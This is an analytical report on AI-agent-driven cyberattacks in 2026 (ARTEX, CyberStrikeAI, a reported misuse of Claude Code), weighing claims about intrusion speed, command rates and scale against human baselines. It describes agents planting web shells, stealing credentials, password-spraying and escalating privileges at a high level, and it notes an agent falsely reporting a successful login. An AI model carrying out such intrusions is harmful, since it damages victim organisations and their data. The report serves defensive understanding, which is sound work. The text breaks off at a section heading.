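The group ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek, plus a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The agents used ARTEX's graph to share what they learned.

*ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agents tried web applications, cloud accounts, mail systems and remote-access connections in parallel, and switched when one route failed. They used only existing techniques. At a pharmaceutical company, for example, an agent combined two known kinds of weakness to get into the cloud environment and then worked its way up to an administrator account covering the whole organisation.

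This persistence probably matters more than raw speed, because a failed attempt costs the operator almost nothing.

The operator still directed the agents. The transcripts contain messages in Chinese, labelled as human instructions, with timestamps in China's time zone. In them, the operator told the agents to install web shells, obtain administrators' passwords and check which machines had security software. The operator also steered the agents towards less protected machines.

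A small contribution from the human operator mattered a great deal in an intrusion at a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory, which contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never replaced. The agent used the keys to read mailboxes and found settings for the organisation's remote-access system in one of them. It then reached the internal network with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 email leak.

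The agent took nearly all the actions in that case, but without two files that the operator had obtained elsewhere, it would have had to find another way in. Someone reading only the victim's logs would see a valid key and a login, and might assume the agent had found both.

CrowdStrike doesn't think the group has a new mission. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the company as writing that such tools allow "a small team to pursue a wider target set" than manual work would support.

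### 1,500 commands an hour

The most widely repeated figure from the campaign, more than 1,500 commands an hour, comes from Kapko's interview with Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers. Meyers said that over the past 15 years, intrusions in which a person types the commands had typically involved up to 40 an hour, and that "with ARTEX, we could see it exceed 1,500 commands an hour". Trent, who summarised CrowdStrike's post in detail, also attributes the figure to comments to the press.

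The claim that AI is 37 times as fast as a person appears in bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), a Thai newspaper article that cites Kapko's. The newspaper seems to have divided 1,500 by 40, which gives 37.5. The two numbers aren't very comparable, and neither is an average. "Could exceed" describes what ARTEX is capable of, and "up to 40" is the top of a typical range.

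A bigger problem is that Meyers didn't say whether the 1,500 commands were for one intrusion or for the whole controller. His next sentence was about what happens "if you diversify that across 200 targets", which suggests the whole controller. The answer changes the comparison with a person completely:

- If the controller issued 1,500 commands an hour and spread them evenly over 200 targets, each target received 7.5 an hour, which is far fewer than a person might type.
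- If only ten intrusions were active at a time, each received 150 an hour, or nearly four times the human figure.
- If each of the 200 targets received 1,500 an hour, the controller was issuing 300,000.

The middle case seems to me the most plausible account of how such a campaign would work, but no published figure confirms it.

 

Kapko also reports requests arriving as often as every 10 seconds. That rate is 360 an hour, so it can't be the same measurement as the 1,500 commands, although the Thai article treats the two as equivalent. One request may have contained several commands, or several agents may have been sending requests at once.

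CrowdStrike's own post gives a different measure of activity, which The Hacker News quotes. The planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. Input tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, each often a short word or part of a longer one.

An agent rereads much of the same history at every step, so a large token count can come from relatively few steps. If each planning step meant reading 100,000 tokens, 1.4 billion tokens would cover 14,000 steps, or about 53 an hour over all 11 days. The real length of a step and of the intrusion could be very different, so the token count is good evidence of sustained automated work but not of speed.

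### CyberStrikeAI: short bursts in a long intrusion

Kaspersky's investigation of another framework, CyberStrikeAI, gives actual durations. The Russian security company published it on 2 November 2026, calling it the first detailed technical analysis of a real AI-automated attack, according to CNews' *«Лаборатория Касперского» представила первый подробный технический анализ реальной атаки на организации* (2026). The targets were educational institutions in Africa and Latin America.

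As with ARTEX, the language model did its planning from the attackers' server. A small program on the victim's machine carried out the commands it received. Zorz gives the timings:

| Activity | Time |
| --- | --- |
| People break in through a database server and look around | About a day |
| No activity | Two weeks |
| The agent secures its access and examines the first machine | Two minutes |
| The agent maps the network | About five hours |
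| Pause | A few days |
| The agent moves to other machines, collects credentials and exports a database | Less than an hour |

The agent was very quick when it was working. It took three to four days to go from installation to control of the network's main administrator accounts, but the activities in the table took only about six hours in total. For more than 90% of the time, it was apparently idle or doing very little.

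ebizLatam's *Kaspersky detecta robo de datos en redes educativas* (2026) has a headline about data theft in under 60 minutes. That is accurate for the last burst, but the whole intrusion lasted more than two weeks. Both figures are useful. A defender who missed the first two weeks still had a few days to find the agent after its installation, but less than an hour once the last burst began.

The human operators probably had something to do with the pauses. They mostly restarted their server during business hours, so someone was presumably managing it as part of a working day. The operators may have been busy with other victims, or the agent may have been waiting for a decision. Kaspersky found signs that the operators spoke Chinese but didn't link them to a known group.

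The same framework can produce a much faster intrusion. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet provider in which the intruder planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. The intruder also got into subscriber records. How long an intrusion takes also depends on the victim's network, the attacker's goal and the operator's working day, so knowing the framework is not enough to predict it.

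### Anthropic's report of November 2025

Before researchers began finding exposed controllers, the best-known evidence from the attackers' side came from Anthropic, the provider of the Claude models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, for espionage. The group's targets included government agencies, banks, technology firms and chemical manufacturers.

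*Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI, cites Anthropic's statement that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical operations without human involvement. People picked the targets, and the model then did reconnaissance, looked for vulnerabilities, and extracted and analysed data. BISI nevertheless describes the operations as modest in scope.

Anthropic also said that the model made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. The company had corrected its announcement, which at first said "thousands of requests per second". Two requests per second would be 7,200 an hour, nearly five times the rate that Meyers gave for ARTEX a year later. The difference doesn't show that attacks slowed down, because a peak in requests isn't comparable to a rate of commands.

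A model provider has an unusually good view of an attack that uses its model, because it can see the operator's prompts and the model's answers for every target at once. Outsiders can't see these records, which was the main criticism of Anthropic's report. Security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders could look for in their own systems. Some also doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic said.

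The 80 to 90% figure has its own weakness, which the Greek intrusion illustrates. It is a share of operations, so each one counts equally. If an agent performs 900 steps and a person performs 100, the agent has done 90% of the work by that count, even if the attack would have failed without one of the person's steps.

The 2026 cases address part of the criticism, because the evidence that agents can carry out most of the steps in an intrusion no longer depends on a single company's account of its own product. CrowdStrike recovered its transcripts from an attacker's controller and published signs of the campaign that other defenders can search for. CloudSEK and SOCRadar also found records on exposed servers.

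Attackers also have more models to choose from now, and VAPOR PANDA used two. Attacks require less skill than before, too. According to Help Net Security, the researchers who studied the attacker with 14 victims concluded that the agent had supplied much of the technical ability the person seemed to lack.

The operator's role has changed much less. In both Anthropic's case and CrowdStrike's, a person chose the targets and the agents did most of the remaining work. The main difference is that a similar setup is now available as free software and can cover far more targets.

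### One controller and many wasted commands

CrowdStrike's account is detailed, but it covers only one controller, whose contents were exposed only some of the time. Meyers told Kapko that the company had observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, which was not quite over. The operators behind the other attacks may have given their agents either more freedom or less.

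The attribution to VAPOR PANDA also rests on CrowdStrike alone. Bot Mutiny found no confirmation from a government or a victim. US officials said in early December that hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX to breach government networks, including systems used by the CIA and the FBI (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). Their statement makes it more believable that Chinese groups use ARTEX, but it doesn't confirm who ran this controller. The attribution hardly matters for questions about tempo, because the times in a transcript would be the same if the operator worked for someone else.

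The command rate is harder to interpret, because many commands achieve nothing. A person who wants to test one password on 50 machines might type a single command that starts a script. An agent might issue 50 commands, lose the results and repeat some of them. Counting commands would make the agent look at least 50 times as active, even though both obtained the same information.

An attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in September 2026 suggests how much of an AI agent's activity can be wasted. The institute said that the agent, which BleepingComputer reports was running on ARTEX, went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes. The attack also generated more than 450,000 requests and 2,500 scripts. Very few of those can have been necessary, since the break-in relied on two flaws. The 12 minutes are therefore a better measure of the intruder's speed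 than the number of requests, which mostly shows how much activity there was for a defender to notice.

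## The FBI warning and internet scans

On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that some ARTEX intrusions went "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours", which is the most widely quoted duration for these intrusions. The warning is a FLASH notice, a short bulletin that describes current attacks and lists technical traces to search for.

Most of the case details in the notice come from companies rather than from the FBI's own investigations. YAC News traced the three-hour figure to Microsoft, so the FBI's notice and Microsoft's report count as one piece of evidence about speed. Articles that repeat the notice add no further evidence. For example, *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reproduces much of it almost word for word.

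### Under three hours to privileged access

Microsoft published its findings on 21 October in *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026). *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that the figure applies to "multiple instances" involving a single group, Storm-0940. The FBI left out the group's name, so its sentence reads like a finding about ARTEX users in general.

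The interval covers reconnaissance, failed attempts, initial access and privilege escalation, but not what the attacker then does with administrator rights, such as stealing data. At the freight company, it would run from the first burst of requests at 09:00 to the discovery of the administrator's password at 11:15. That intrusion would count as "under three hours", even though the thieves didn't finish copying the records until 15:00.

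"Initial targeting" could mean the moment when an operator gives ARTEX a target or when the first request reaches the target's systems. Cisco Talos reports that the frameworks can look up a target in existing maps of the internet, so the two moments can be some time apart. That research would not appear in the target's own logs.

The word "some" leaves unclear how many intrusions were fast and how many there were in total. "Under three hours" is an upper limit for the fast ones, which might all have taken close to three hours or might include a few that took ten minutes. The attack on the Dutch vulnerability institute took 12 minutes to get from first access to full control, which shows that parts of an intrusion can go much faster than three hours. Three hours isn't an average either, because an average would include the slower intrusions.

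Even an average of all the successful intrusions could mislead, because it would leave out the failures. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed. Suppose the group attacked 100 organisations, gained privileged access at ten of them within three hours, and failed at the other 90. The average for the successes would be under three hours, but most targets would never have lost control of an administrator account.

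The figure may also apply mainly to cloud services, the focus of Microsoft's investigation. In the cloud, a single change to an account's role can give it administrator rights, whereas the thieves at the freight company had to search a server for a password. It is unclear whether the fast cases include customers of the software company ConnectWise, where the attackers started with an application that already had extensive rights. If they do, part of the speed came from the supplier's access and not from the agents.

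The three-hour figure is still useful for planning, because an organisation that needs longer to respond would have been too late to prevent privileged access in these cases.

### The South Korean financial institutions

The FBI names two campaigns. In the first, attackers seeking money stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. YAC News reports that the FBI credits this account to CrowdStrike, the security company Zscaler and CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions.

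CrowdStrike attributed the attacks to a Chinese-speaking attacker, partly because the attacker had left a directory open on the server that hosted ARTEX, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). Greig reports that Zscaler found ARTEX attacks beyond South Korea, against dozens of industries in several countries.

The figure of 67,000 shows how much harm the campaign did but not how fast it was, because a single customer database can hold that many records and a person can copy it about as quickly as an agent can.

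### ConnectWise and the 2,250 tenants

The second campaign went through ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which needs extensive access to customers' Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts to protect their data. Attackers stole credentials belonging to the service and used them to sign in to customers' environments. The FBI counts "downstream tenants". A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a shared cloud service, and these are downstream because the attackers reached them through a supplier.

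Accounts disagree about what happened to the tenants. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 of them. The FBI's notice at first said that the compromise "enabled access to" that many, and gHale repeated this wording on 17 November. Two days later, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) republished the notice, which now said that the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" the tenants. The FBI had apparently changed the wording without announcing a correction.

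Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* also refers to attempted sign-ins. *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* (Rojas, 2026) makes the strongest contrary claim, with a summary saying that the group used ARTEX "to breach" all 2,250. Two days earlier, Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) had pointed out that Microsoft's report was narrower than a headline about 2,250 "hacked" tenants.

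"Attempted sign-ins" is the safest wording. Kapko reports that Microsoft didn't say how many customers the attackers had compromised, and warned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean they accessed or stole data. In several environments, Microsoft did find that the agents had gone further, for example by exploring the directory, adding credentials so they could return, and changing privileged roles. So there was more than one serious intrusion, but probably far fewer than 2,250.

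#### 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute

Microsoft's most striking speed figure has a similar problem. Kapko quotes the company saying the group reached the 2,250 tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". The same article gives 2,900 failures a minute as the peak of an earlier, unsuccessful campaign, in which the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. That campaign ended on 14 October, and the group turned to ConnectWise the next day.

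The rate in the summary of the successful campaign probably came from the failed one, though both campaigns may have reached it. Greig also attributes the rate to the ConnectWise attack, but supports it with 111,000 failed logins on 11 October, four days before that attack began.

The rate is also a peak; the group averaged 26 failed attempts a minute over four days, or about 151,000 in total. Nearly 98% of the activity was lockout responses, meaning the system was already refusing logins to those accounts. An ordinary script can produce thousands of useless login attempts, so the rate is very weak evidence of what AI agents add. The attack on ConnectWise's customers worked because the group had stolen credentials that their systems already trusted.

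### Noisy traffic and little time to respond

The FBI says ARTEX produces "high volumes of forensically noisy traffic", meaning it leaves many traces, and that this traffic may set off alerts. It also says the attacks move so fast that defenders have limited time to coordinate a response before the attackers reach their objective.

The FBI's examples support the first claim. In one, agents sent more than 500 requests to look for unlisted pages on a website. In another, they listed over 110,000 entries in the directory that a Windows network uses to track its users and machines. Very few employees would ever do either.

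The traces may still go unnoticed. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and applications built by separate business units. The freight company's supplier portal is a typical example, and five hundred strange requests to a system like that may not set off an alert.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The three-hour interval ends with privileged access, and the FBI gives no figure for the time between gaining that access and reaching the objective. It cites Microsoft again, along with another source. Microsoft argued that 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute left defenders "little time to detect and respond", which Greig paraphrased as no time for human defenders. But a high rate of failed logins doesn't by itself bring the attacker closer to the objective, and it makes the attack easier to notice. Cisco Talos says,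 more carefully, that the frameworks' speed "can make it impossible" for people to identify, assess and react to an attack in time.

Coordinating a response can take time. At the freight company, the analyst needed 40 minutes just to get permission to take two systems out of service. Software that blocks an action automatically doesn't need permission each time. The FBI's list includes attempts to move to domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts on a Windows network. The agents were fast in that case too, but security software on the machines blocked the attempts without a person having to read an alert.

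### The language models that attackers use

The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on ARTEX servers controlled by attackers, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. Like the transcripts from exposed servers, this finding may not represent more careful groups. It also shows which models attackers chose, not which worked best.

Cost was one reason the FBI gave for the popularity of the Flash models, but some attackers don't pay for their models. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, describes research that Amazon published on the same day as the FBI's notice. Amazon found groups with links to China that were using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services. The groups then used the stolen access to run the models that searched for more credentials. A group with stolen credentials can use an expensive model as easily as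 a cheap one, at least until the owner notices the charges.

If the FBI is right about the Flash models, stricter safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI would leave much of this activity untouched.

### How internet scans find exposed servers

The FBI also wrote that researchers had found more than 1,600 publicly exposed ARTEX consoles by early November. A console is the web page from which an operator controls the framework. In an article on the notice, Greig credits the count to Censys.

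An internet scanner tries to connect to public addresses and records the responses, including details such as web page titles. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company of the same name has collected such data continually since 2015. Researchers can search the records for a feature that identifies a particular program. Cisco Talos, for example, searched for pages titled "PentAGI" and found more than 700 reachable copies of that framework.

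Suppose the freight company hires a penetration tester, who installs ARTEX on a rented server and leaves the console open to the internet. When a scanner connects to the server and recognises the page, the count rises by one. The same would happen if the server belonged to an espionage group, or if the tester had installed ARTEX out of curiosity and never used it.

The published counts differ in what they include. In the summary of its post, Censys gave a lower figure than the FBI, 1,465 hosts. A host is a machine on the internet, and one host can run several consoles, which might explain the difference. The two figures may also come from different days. At the end of November, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a broader count by Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems.

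| Source | What it counted | Number | Date in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Censys | Hosts running exposed copies of ARTEX | 1,465 | Early November |
| FBI, citing Censys | Exposed ARTEX consoles | More than 1,600 | Early November |
| Cisco Talos | Reachable copies of PentAGI | More than 700 | 13 November |
| Abdullahi, on Shadowserver | Exposed AI hacking tools | About 4,200 | 30 November |

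The Hacker News' headline figure of 7,596 new ARTEX consoles since the original was withdrawn is larger than any of these. It is probably a running total that includes consoles that have since gone offline.

### Why the counts don't measure attacks

Scans miss any console behind a firewall or on a private network, so the FBI thinks the true number of ARTEX installations is likely significantly higher. Scans can also miss consoles that look different from the original, such as forks that, according to YAC News, use harmless-looking page titles as a disguise. They can't find frameworks that have no web console. Cisco Talos describes one called Hephaestus, which runs from the command line and which operators can control entirely through Telegram.

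The counts also include many servers that have nothing to do with crime. InternetUA reports that Silas Cutler, who wrote Censys's post, said authorised testers use many of the ARTEX installations. InternetUA also says it is unclear why hundreds of the installations were open to the internet, since ARTEX doesn't require it. The console's open default setting is a likely reason. Other servers may be honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Censys's *Unmasking Deception* warns that machines on the internet aren't always what they appear to be, and that no law requires disclosure of their real purpose.

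TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of more than 1,400 copies, or about 140, were in use alongside other malicious tools. That figure isn't a reliable minimum for the number of attackers, because lawful testers use many of the same tools.

An attack from an ARTEX server might be the work of someone other than the server's owner. More than 800 of the ARTEX installations that Censys found had no password, so anyone who came across one could have launched attacks from it. YAC News adds that 62 installations were running the copy with the hidden backdoor in early November.

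The number of consoles therefore measures how widely available the tools are. The number of attacks depends on what operators do with them, which varies widely, so one busy console can matter more than many idle ones. VAPOR PANDA used a single controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, which is more than the 126 attacks by AI agents that CrowdStrike said it had observed in nearly all of October, although the two figures must count different things.

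## How these intrusions differ from those run by people

An intrusion that takes under three hours is remarkable only if people usually take longer. The best figures on people are from 2025, a year in which Mandiant did not think AI had directly caused breaches. Most of these figures can't be compared with the ARTEX cases because they measure different intervals.

### How fast people were in 2025

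The best-known figure, Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days, is a poor measure of speed because it depends on when somebody discovers the intrusion and how long the intruder wants to stay. The median for espionage and North Korean IT workers is 122 days because these intruders are patient, not because they work slowly. Mandiant also found dwell times of nearly 400 days in cases involving a backdoor called BRICKSTORM. A spy may take over a mail server on the first day and spend the rest of that time reading mail.

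Ransomware cases come closer to showing how long the work takes, because the attackers usually announce themselves when they finish. When victims learned of the attack from the attackers, Mandiant found a median dwell time of five days. That probably covers the whole intrusion, including nights, weekends and waiting. Mandiant also describes ransomware groups as "frequently seizing administrative control within hours" of entry, so they seem to have spent most of the five days on later stages, such as finding and destroying backups.

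The median hand-off time of 22 seconds covers only the period up to the first trace of the second group, so it doesn't measure the length of an intrusion either. That trace may only be the arrival of the group's malware on the machine, which the group may not use until much later. In one 2025 case, the first group infected a computer through a compromised website and installed the second group's tool about 70 minutes later. The second group started working in the network about 45 minutes after that.

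Mandiant also estimates that attackers exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the patch in 2025. In 2018 the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few extreme cases can put the average before the patch even when most exploitation comes after it. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average would be seven days before the patch. The figure also can't be compared with exploit_agent, which needs a patch before it can start.

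Breakout time is more useful because it ends with an action by the intruder. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The company describes that average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

Two of these figures can be roughly compared with the published agent cases, and neither comparison shows that agents are clearly faster. Ransomware groups often gained administrative control within hours, and some ARTEX intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours, including reconnaissance. In the CyberStrikeAI attack on an internet provider, the intruder planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. Reaching a second machine therefore took less than 13 minutes, which is faster than the criminal average but far slower than the record. In Kaspersky's case, days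 passed between the agent's installation and its move to other machines.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on the same network

Comparisons between real incidents are weak because the victims differ. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people and agents the same target, a university's computer science network. Everyone started with student-level access. The researchers paid each of the ten professionals $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Two versions of ARTEMIS, built on different language models, ran for 16 hours over two days, but only the first ten hours counted.

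For each vulnerability, participants scored from one point for a minor observation to eight for a critical flaw, plus points for how hard the flaw was to find and exploit. Anyone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, if a critical flaw carried three extra points for finding it and five for exploiting it, a participant who exploited it would score 16, and one who only confirmed it would score ten.

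The better version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, between two people who scored 111.4 and 90.0. The winner had done a lot of reconnaissance before the official start, which may have helped. The other version of ARTEMIS came seventh, ahead of five of the ten professionals. The best of the existing systems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, came 11th. Three others found nothing, because two refused the task and one got stuck during reconnaissance.

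ARTEMIS was much less reliable than the professionals. Seven of the 22 submissions from its two versions were invalid, compared with two of the professionals' 71. In one case, the server returned a code that normally means success, so ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. But the server had sent it back to the login page, as a person would have seen at once.

Each side also missed things that the other found. Eight of the ten people took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS had trouble with the interface, reported some lesser faults in the tool and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its web page. The people gave up when their browsers failed, although six of them had found the same flaw on a newer server.

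The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. It found each at least once, so its main difficulty was recognising what was worth pursuing. The best professionals were more likely to use one flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to report the flaw and look for another.

#### Cost and speed

The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and five of its 11 submissions were invalid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

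The study offers little evidence that agents are faster than people on a single network. ARTEMIS usually went longer between submissions than the people did. Codex finished in under 20 minutes, but only because it stopped early.

The test was also easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so ARTEMIS could be noisy without being stopped. Ten people were also too few for meaningful statistical tests of the ranking.

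### Newer models on practice networks

ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested newer models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

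AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to a summary by AppSec Adventures (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the range in two of ten attempts.

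AISI then tested Mythos Preview again. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it became the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, the second of which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The only available counts are from a small site, tokenfeed, whose *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* gives six successes in ten on the company network and three in ten on the industrial one.

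AI models also perform better at cyber attacks when they are given more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each with different amounts of computing power. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase produced a similar improvement. The gains did not stop at any amount tested.

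Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, was more sceptical of the April results. By his calculation, a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. A model that succeeds three times in ten needs 3.3 attempts on average for each success. If the later count of six in ten is right, it needs only 1.7. Each success would then cost about half as much, at the same price per attempt.

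Reliability also matters less to an attacker than to a penetration tester, because an attacker who fails to break into one company can try another, while a tester has to examine the client's network.

ARTEMIS often stopped after finding a flaw, but the range tests show that newer models can connect many steps and take control of a whole network. The tests don't show whether these models would beat the best professional at the university. AISI estimated how long people would take instead of testing people alongside the models, and it used networks it had made vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute's caveat that Mythos Preview was "explicitly directed and given network access".

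These results date from spring 2026, and models have been improving quickly. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have nearly tripled between April and November. But most ARTEX attackers used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, so the strongest models' results may overstate what a typical ARTEX agent could do.

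### Seven differences side by side

People and agents also differ in which targets are worth attacking. The security consultancy TrustedSec explains why in *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*. Attackers have traditionally preferred flaws in widely used products, because one exploit can work against thousands of victims. If the freight company had written its own supplier portal, few skilled attackers would have spent the afternoon it might take to find a flaw that was useless anywhere else. An agent greatly reduces the effort of finding such a flaw, which makes custom software more worthwhile to attack.

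Noise is harder to compare, because agents and scripts both often leave many traces and investigators rarely publish counts for either. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports that Amazon executives think attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

In the table below, "measured" means someone counted or timed something, or observed it in a controlled test. "Reported" means investigators or other specialists described it without publishing enough detail for others to check it. "Inferred" entries are conclusions from other evidence.

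| Aspect | Intrusions run by people | Intrusions run by agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Measured: 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine. Reported: often hours to administrative control | Reported: under three hours to privileged access in some cases |
| Actions per hour | Reported: up to 40 commands | Reported: more than 1,500 commands, possibly spread over many targets |
| Simultaneous targets | Inferred: a few per person when the work is done by hand | Reported: more than 200 organisations in 11 days from one controller, though not necessarily all at once |
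| Noise | Reported: from very quiet espionage to conspicuous ransomware | Measured: more than 450,000 requests in one attack. Reported: high in general |
| Persistence after failure | Measured: nobody got into the old university server after their browsers failed | Measured: both versions of ARTEMIS got in. Reported: ARTEX agents switch to another route when blocked |
| Operator skill | Inferred: high on unfamiliar networks, although criminals can buy access and tools | Reported: minimal expertise can be enough |
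| Choice of target | Reported: a preference for flaws in widely used products | Reported: neglected systems as well. Inferred: more custom-built software |

Persistence is the only row with a measured, like-for-like comparison, and that comparison covers a single server. The largest apparent gap is in commands per hour, but the two reported figures may not cover the same number of targets. The number of targets is better evidence of a change, because CrowdStrike could read the target files on the attackers' controller.

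### Were skilled criminals already this fast?

One objection to the warnings is that criminals with good scripts were already working at this speed, and the figures from 2025 support it. Besides the 27-second breakout, SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of entry. That is faster than the 12 minutes the agent needed to take full control of a system at the Dutch vulnerability institute, although the tasks were different.

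AI may have sped up some intrusions in 2025. CrowdStrike found that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% that year, so its breakout times aren't a purely human baseline. But the percentage doesn't show how many of the fast intrusions involved AI, and using AI to write a phishing email doesn't help an attacker move through a network faster. Ordinary automation can explain the most extreme cases. Nobody can study an unfamiliar machine and choose the next one in 27 seconds, so that intruder had probably prepared a script or already knew where to go.

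Scripts are fast as long as the network looks the way their author expected. Suppose an intruder at the freight company runs a script that looks for passwords in three common places. If one of them contains the administrator's password, the script may finish in seconds, and an agent would be no quicker. If all three are empty, the script stops, and a person has to look around the server and decide what to try next. If that person is asleep, the intrusion waits until morning. An agent can read the result and try a fourth place immediately.

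An agent therefore saves the most time when something goes wrong. That advantage won't appear in a list of the fastest intrusions, because nearly everything went right in those cases. A fair test would compare how long people and agents take to recover from the same failure, but nobody has published such a comparison for real intrusions.

Speed against one target is also a poor guide to how many targets a group can handle. If a skilled intruder needed three hours per organisation, attacking 200 organisations would take 600 hours, or about 11 days for seven people working eight hours a day. VAPOR PANDA covered that many from a single controller. This takes much less labour, but a well-staffed espionage service could have managed the same campaign by hand.

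CrowdStrike confirmed activity after entry at only nine of the organisations. At three hours each, one person could carry out nine intrusions in 27 hours, within an ordinary working week, but the group couldn't have known in advance which nine to choose. With agents, it could try all 200 and have the operator concentrate on the ones worth pursuing.

The objection therefore largely holds for a single intrusion that goes smoothly, but it is much weaker for intrusions that run into obstacles and for campaigns against hundreds of organisations.

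### Old techniques and automated follow-up

The agents mostly use familiar methods inside a network. Attackers were already getting in through software flaws in 32% of the 2025 investigations where Mandiant could identify the entry route, and with stolen credentials in another 9%. The ARTEX campaigns also relied on known flaws and stolen credentials. TrustedSec finds very little new in the network behaviour of these frameworks, which run the same scanners and web tools that testers have used for years. It also cites Microsoft's account of the group Storm-3358, which used ARTEX alongside conventional automated tools.

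An agent can now follow up a tool's result without waiting for a person to read it. It can also pursue a mistaken idea for hours. TrustedSec points out that repeated attempts improve an investigation only if the model learns from the responses.

This also reduces how much the operator needs to know. Greig quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. The agents can supply technical knowledge, but the best-documented campaign is weak evidence for the FBI's claim, because VAPOR PANDA had been breaking into organisations since 2021. In the Greek intrusion, its operator also supplied the old files that the agent used to get in, which a beginner with the same software would not have had.

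Small groups can afford AI agents too. Cornelißen puts the AI fees for some ARTEX campaigns at up to $1,500, which would pay for 25 hours of a professional's work at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give. For the same money, an attacker can have agents investigate every odd response from a forgotten supplier portal, even if most lead nowhere.

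## How much time defenders have to detect an intrusion

Defenders stop an intrusion when their response time, counted from the first observable sign, is shorter than the detection window. At the freight company, the response took nine hours, but the window was six.

The defender loses an hour whether an alert waits an hour in a queue or the intruder finishes an hour sooner. We can therefore compare the effects of faster attacks and more attacks by the hours each takes from the defender.

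### An illustrative calculation

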